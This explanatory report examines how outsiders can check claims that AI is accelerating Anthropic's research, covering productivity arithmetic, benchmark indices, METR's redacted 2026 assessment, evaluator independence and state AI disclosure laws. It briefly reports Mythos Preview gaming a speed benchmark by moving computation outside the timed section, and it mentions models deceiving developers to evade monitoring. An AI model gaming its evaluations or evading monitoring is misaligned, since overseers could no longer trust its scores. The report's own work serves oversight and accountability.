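Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. The essay's introduction gives the same eightfold figure but compares it with 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the claimed increase larger. Outsiders cannot tell which baseline is right.

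Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to estimate what the increase would mean for research. Others at METR disagree with the note's conclusions.

The calculation uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

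Here β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and "other work" covers everything else, such as thinking and designing experiments. If coding took half the time, code output rose eightfold and other work stayed the same, then

research gain = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The gain is much smaller than eight because code is only useful together with the other work, which did not increase. The gain depends heavily on β. It would be about 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and about 4.3 if coding took 70%. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Anthropic could replace this guess with records of how its researchers spent their time.

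The result depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. The gain is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 3.07 if it is a good one. In the first case, engineers must now write code about 23 times as fast and spend only a sixth of their time on it. In the second, they write code about four times as fast and do almost nothing else.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa also worked out what happens without that assumption.

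| Assumption about the new code | Research gain |
|---|---|
| Worth as much per line as the old code | 2.83 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 |

The factor of 1.83 comes from ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial, who wrote more lines when they could use AI. With so few people, the true factor could have been from 1.22 to 2.57, and it may be different for newer models. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a real increase in code of about 4.4 times.

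Engineers may also write code that hardly matters, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project, because AI makes it so easy to write, and that would lower the gain further. But the table assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the first figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

Anyone can redo this arithmetic, but only Anthropic can see the code. With one sample from before AI and one from now, an outside reviewer could compare how many lines each needs for the same job. The reviewer should also ask who counts as an engineer, since Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months.

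### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. In the system card, Anthropic said its staff reported a fourfold gain, but it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as before. The company said that doubling the speed of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

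Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a very different answer:

overall progress = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold gain in researcher speed speeds up progress 1.77 times, and a gain of about 3.5-fold doubles it. A true fourfold gain would therefore speed up progress 2.14 times, which is past Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic's statement implies that doubling progress would take a gain of about 40-fold. If Anthropic's model has the same form, its exponent on researcher speed must be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress only 1.3 times.

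The same survey answer can therefore support opposite conclusions about the threshold, depending on an exponent that nobody knows well. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published its method. An outsider should ask for the exponent and the evidence for it before arguing about whether the staff work four times as fast.

### Scores of unreleased models

Developers can also measure the models themselves with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Anthropic once used a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous capability, reasoning that a model that failed them was unlikely to be speeding up research much. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the thresholds set for these tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them this way.

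In one task, the model has to make a small AI training program run faster. Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world speed-up in training.

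Someone also has to check how the model got its score. In this task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the part of the program being timed. Anthropic found and excluded those runs. An outsider who saw only a final score would not know how the model got it, just as a Theranos visitor with a correct blood result would not know which machine had produced it.

To track how fast models improve, Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index. The index is adapted from a public one by the research group Epoch AI. A statistical model places the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic then fits one straight line to the scores of earlier models over time and another to those of later models, and divides the second slope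 by the first. If the index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 20 points a year in the later one, the ratio would be 2.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model it chose as the start of the second line. Anthropic published both ends of that range, but a company could publish only one without lying. Anthropic had few models to fit the lines to, and few benchmarks hard enough to measure the newest model precisely. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks could also have changed that model's score.

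Outsiders can test released models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and found that the models' skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests cover only released models, and the models a developer uses internally may be more capable.

To check these measurements, outsiders need the developer's permission and enough time. Before release, outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers had little time and could run only a limited number of experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound. A rushed test can make a model look weaker than it is, which matters when the developer might prefer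 a low figure.

### What caused the gain

Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's previous trend. If AI had caused the jump, the company might have crossed its own threshold. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models then available had not helped significantly. The company called this its most direct evidence and also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

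The explanation is plausible. The models available during that work were weaker. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

But asking who made an advance does not show how much sooner it came because of AI. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would take six months to test by hand, and AI agents cut that to four. The researcher deserves credit for the idea, but AI saved two months. Small savings like this across hundreds of projects could speed up a company's research without anyone naming AI as the source of an advance.

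Anthropic also investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought or different in kind. The company acknowledges selection bias, since it focused on claims in the model's favor. For the advances it credited to people, it relied on interviews with them.

Even a full explanation of the jump would not have shown whether Mythos Preview met the threshold, because any AI help in building it came from earlier models and its own effect on later models had not yet appeared. Anthropic decided that the model fell short mainly because it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The official responsible for the safety policy made this qualitative judgment, and Anthropic was less confident in it than in its judgment of any earlier model.

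Holmes also said that she could not explain her machines without giving away secrets. A developer in Anthropic's position can show its evidence to a reviewer who has promised to keep it confidential, as Theranos could have done with Walgreens. Besides the interviews, the reviewer would need dated records of the main experiments, including which ones AI agents wrote or ran, to check whether people remembered correctly how little help they had.

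### What OpenAI and Google publish

AI developers define their thresholds for AI-accelerated research in ways that are hard to compare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, compressed into one. A model could meet OpenAI's definition by helping each researcher a great deal and still not meet Anthropic's because limited computing power slowed the company's overall progress.

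Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. That share does not measure how much more code Google produces. If engineers wrote 100 lines by hand one year, then wrote 50 and had AI write 50 the next, the share would go from zero to 50% with no increase in output. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, but this forecast does not measure what the company's systems do now.

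OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta let METR assess the AI agents they used internally in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about the risk that such agents act against their developers' wishes, which is a separate question from how much they speed up research.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies could track in the same way. One is how researchers divide their time, which would provide the β in Kwa's formula. Others are the share of research spending that goes to computing, and how much computing power goes to the company's own AI agents compared with training models or serving customers. None is conclusive alone. For example, computing's share of spending could rise because chips became more expensive. But a developer that reported little benefit from AI while its agents used a fast-growing share of its computing power would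 need to explain the discrepancy.

Chan and colleagues also rate how commercially sensitive each measure is. Staff surveys and benchmark scores rank low, so companies can publish them fairly freely. The breakdown of computing power ranks high, because it would show competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Companies therefore have the least reason to hide some of the figures that are easiest to misread. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from sites like LinkedIn and get a rough estimate of total computing power from spending, but they can't work out in detail what the computing power is used for. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and possibly publish industry-wide totals.

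Companies would still collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organizations run the surveys and other measurements to a common standard. Even accurate figures could give little warning of a sharp acceleration. If AI did almost everything but humans still chose the direction of research, that task could slow the whole process. Automating it might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures.

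## An outside check in practice: METR at Anthropic in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic let a team from METR, the nonprofit that had criticized Anthropic's February survey, start work inside the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. It is the most complete outside assessment so far of a developer's internal research capability. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

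### What METR could examine

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or a little more than half a year of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models. It used most of them to analyze data.

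*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received. The list includes figures on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR saw unreleased models' scores but did not use the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try them. News of the arrangement could easily give the opposite impression. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that six METR researchers received company laptops, office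 space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

METR was therefore studying records, much as Kingshuk Das did at Theranos when he judged the Edison from its validation reports and failed controls. Records can be very informative, and METR could ask the researchers who produced them to explain the numbers. But it had to trust that Anthropic had tested the models properly and handed over the results that mattered. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

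### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's index of hundreds of benchmarks, which the company had used for Claude Mythos Preview. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

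| Analysis | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. The 1.9 figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for METR's choice of models or its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed.

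That assumption matters because a benchmark score is only the share of tasks a model solves. Suppose a new model solves 70% of the tasks and the previous one solved 50%. A small improvement in ability could explain the gain if the tasks are all about equally hard, but the new model must be much better if some are far harder than others. When METR changed the assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so no one can tell from the scores alone which is right.

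METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models also helped distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10, the index rises 20 points that year, as if progress had doubled, but only 10 the next. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data this way, with Mythos Preview as the jump. The newer internal models continued along the steeper line, which made a lasting change more plausible. Adding them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

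The figure might still be too high. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. Its models are also getting close to the top scores on more and more benchmarks, which makes the newest models harder to measure.

METR based its overall judgment of "about twice" on the index and on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team agreed with it, but not all. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was uncertain how far these gains carry over to more open-ended work. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

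### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate did not apply to late 2025, when other factors probably played a large role. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. This figure changes a good deal under the other estimates METR thought possible. With the same 80% share, it would be 1.24 times if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 times if the overall pace were 3 times the old one. If AI caused only slightly more than half of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old one.

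The interviews help explain why METR could not give a more exact answer. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

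Employees also estimated their own gains in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. According to Brinsa, the average estimate in October was that the best internal model made their work about 12 times as fast, which METR considered very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster researchers would need to be for overall progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, progress in methods would have to triple for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

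Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power does not grow faster, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, but the agreement depends on her model. In April Anthropic had implied that researchers would need about a 40-fold gain to double progress. By that calculation, a 12-fold gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

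### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of the report, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot see the analysis behind that conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

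The redactions also prevent other experts from giving a second opinion. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Another expert might read the same evidence, accept it as genuine, and still conclude that AI had caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason METR reported without endorsing. This is a better argument for secrecy than Theranos had, since a rival can't buy an unreleased model and measure it. But outsiders can't judge whether every redaction was necessary.

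The redaction rights that Anthropic announced in October sound narrower than the one in METR's November notice, which covers "any non-public information". Sizov reports that Anthropic gave up its right to block publication and could require redactions only in limited categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and its model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. The assessment began two months before the announcement, so it may have run on different terms. If it did not, the categories must be wider than the published examples suggest.

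A company's formal rights don't reliably predict how much the public will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. That review was based only on the company's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on training data and interviews, which contained much more that a competitor might want.

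METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also had little redacted. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Each company had given METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR was investigating whether AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and it could collect part of the evidence by testing the models itself. But it needed a company's own history to find out how fast that company's research was moving, and such history is harder to publish without revealing methods.

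The earlier exercise also had weaknesses. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions explicitly only when it considered them highly relevant, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to them. More evidence was missing from the November report, but the report disclosed this far more clearly.

Anthropic has accepted the main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

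On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report but could not give the committee the unredacted version or the missing information (White 2026). She called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

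### The two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a private one, and Brinsa quotes from both.

| Source | How much AI was speeding up research |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
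| METR's calculation from figures in the private version | 1.97, according to one leading indicator |

The public sentence matches the private central estimate, which was below two. But a reader would take "not yet" to mean Anthropic was fairly sure, and the private version shows it was not. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such measurement. If the 1.97 was as uncertain as METR's later estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and equally likely to be too high or too low, the true figure had nearly an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but it would have needed very good reasons to rule out a figure of 2 or more.

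A doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and AI need only be a plausible cause. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which the policy treats as an early warning.

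At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on November 5, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

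Since an expectation is enough to meet the threshold, the two sides now agree that Anthropic has met it. They still disagree about whether it had done so by the time METR finished its work. METR's figure does not settle this, partly because METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much. If that pace was a fifth higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only 1.67 times the policy's baseline.

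This is a dispute about understatement, and nobody has shown fraud. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a report of its central estimate, but it left out the part of the company's assessment that would have worried readers most. Anthropic gave METR the private text that revealed the omission. The public did not learn until November that the company had considered a factor above two plausible in August.

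### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, seven weeks before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised to embed outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors governments place in large banks. Gyges objected that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

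METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this closeness means METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who may not audit a company run by their friends or partners. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

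Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth money, even if METR accepts no cash. METR received ten million dollars from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. This funding link is too indirect to show that Anthropic influenced the report. The tokens are a more direct benefit, though METR says it used them mostly for this work.

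Anthropic's standard for evaluators is that they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting the financial part than the operational part. It cannot do this kind of work without Anthropic's permission, and it acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its report on the four developers, it wrote that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. But METR also said that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its judgment calls, and readers can't tell how often.

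METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public several times. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence the company presented. It also prepared an updated review to match corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but told readers to consult the original. In November it disclosed the redactions prominently and said the August report should have given a less reassuring figure.

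The finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence of independence, because it was not clearly unwelcome to Anthropic. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they did not simply confirm what they already believed.

Gyges is right that METR is too small to supervise Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. The equivalent of two and a half people could study one question for eleven weeks, but not follow what the whole company was doing. METR's small size limits what it could have noticed by chance more than it weakens its answer to the question it studied.

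The objection about authority is the most serious. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. It could report the cancellation but not prevent it, whereas Theranos could not have called off part of a federal inspection.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publish a review of its conflicts of interest. That would help readers judge the personal and financial ties, and METR could arrange it without asking Anthropic. But it would not let METR insist on seeing how Anthropic used its computing power.

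## What the law makes an AI developer disclose

METR could ask Anthropic for records, but it had no legal right to them. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to disclose some of what they know about their models' risks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three rely mainly on documents that the developer writes itself. Securities law also covers some of the same claims, because it forbids companies to deceive the people who buy their shares.

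### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Before the law took effect, DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

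A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

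When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model that stays inside the company does not require this report. The developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. If a company used a model for its own research for nine months before releasing it, the state might receive three summaries during that time that the public could not see.

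Those summaries might not mention how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A doubling of research speed is not such a risk in itself, but a developer might assess it as a cause of one, for example because faster research could produce a model that escapes control before anyone has built adequate safeguards. The act requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that made none would have nothing to send, although it might then be violating its own framework.

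Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

### Misleading statements and redactions

SB 53 bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

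These bans could be difficult to apply, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. Anthropic sounded more confident in public than in private that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. To win a case over that statement, California would first have to connect it to catastrophic risk or to the company's framework, then show that leaving out the private doubts was materially misleading. Anthropic could answer that the statement matched its central estimate and that publishing it was honest and reasonable.

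Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the act where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It does not need an official's approval first, but the published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer might explain, for instance, that it removed a table of computing power by project because competitors could use it to infer the company's methods.

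The developer must keep the redacted information for five years. This would help an investigator who arrived late, as prosecutors did for Theranos's clinical database. But the duty covers only what the developer removed from the document, not the survey answers, experiment logs and other raw data behind it. The duty also doesn't apply to METR's November report, because METR published that report itself and the act covers documents that developers publish to comply with it.

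### Employees who report a problem

Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, and may not punish them for reporting one. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the act.

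An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. These rules address part of the problem Erika Cheung faced at Theranos, where being legally right was little help against a company with expensive lawyers.

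Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must update the employee who made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. At Theranos, Tyler Shultz's warning reached a director because that director was his grandfather.

The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who noticed that the company was understating how much of its research was done by AI would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the act. Neither the act nor the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets protects someone who tells a journalist.

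### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days.

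A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the act. Large developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must pay the office's costs. They also need its agreement to follow any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the standard three months.

The office's power to consider additional reporting requirements may matter more than any of these duties. It could ask for the figures that are hardest for outsiders to estimate, such as how much computing power a company gives to AI agents working on its own research. Chan and colleagues proposed that governments collect such figures in confidence. New York has yet to write the rules that will determine whether it collects them.

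New York's RAISE Act leaves the main penalties to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The department's office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's enforcement authority as broad. Earlier drafts also included two useful checks, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but New York dropped them during the negotiations.

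### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois kept both in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit provisions in January 2028.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the act's main section. The auditor must use people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

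The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. This is close to the confidential inspection that Theranos could have offered Walgreens. The section under audit also contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor has good reason to compare public claims with private ones. If such audits had existed in August 2026, an auditor could have read both versions of Anthropic's risk report.

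But the auditor judges whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, and can do so without measuring anything. A company could follow its framework and still estimate its research speed poorly. The developer also chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even though its fee is fixed.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the officials ask for access to the report, the act again allows redactions. A later section exempts "any unredacted version" in the officials' possession from public records requests. The legislature evidently thought they might obtain one, but the act does not explain how.

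### What an official can see

None of the three state acts gives officials the power to visit an AI developer unannounced, read its original records or question its staff, as federal inspectors did at Theranos.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California requires public reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation for the authorities. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. These duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own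 research.

| Law | What officials receive | Who can demand more |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody, under the act itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | The new office, by writing rules for further reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration; redacted audit reports from 2028 | The auditor, who can see unredacted material |
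| EU AI Act | Documentation on request; reports of serious incidents | The Commission, which can also test the model |

State officials may have other powers. An attorney general who sues a developer can demand its records and question employees under oath, but first needs grounds to sue. New York's financial regulator may also supervise developers much as it supervises banks. Before the amendments, lawyers writing in the National Law Review told developers to expect detailed document requests and comprehensive reviews. That forecast was based on the regulator's past conduct in cybersecurity, and the amended act contains no such procedure.

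Under these laws, officials will therefore depend heavily on tips from employees, like those Tyler Shultz and Cheung sent to regulators about Theranos. But the laws don't give officials who receive a tip the right to visit the company the next morning and check.

### Securities law as a second route

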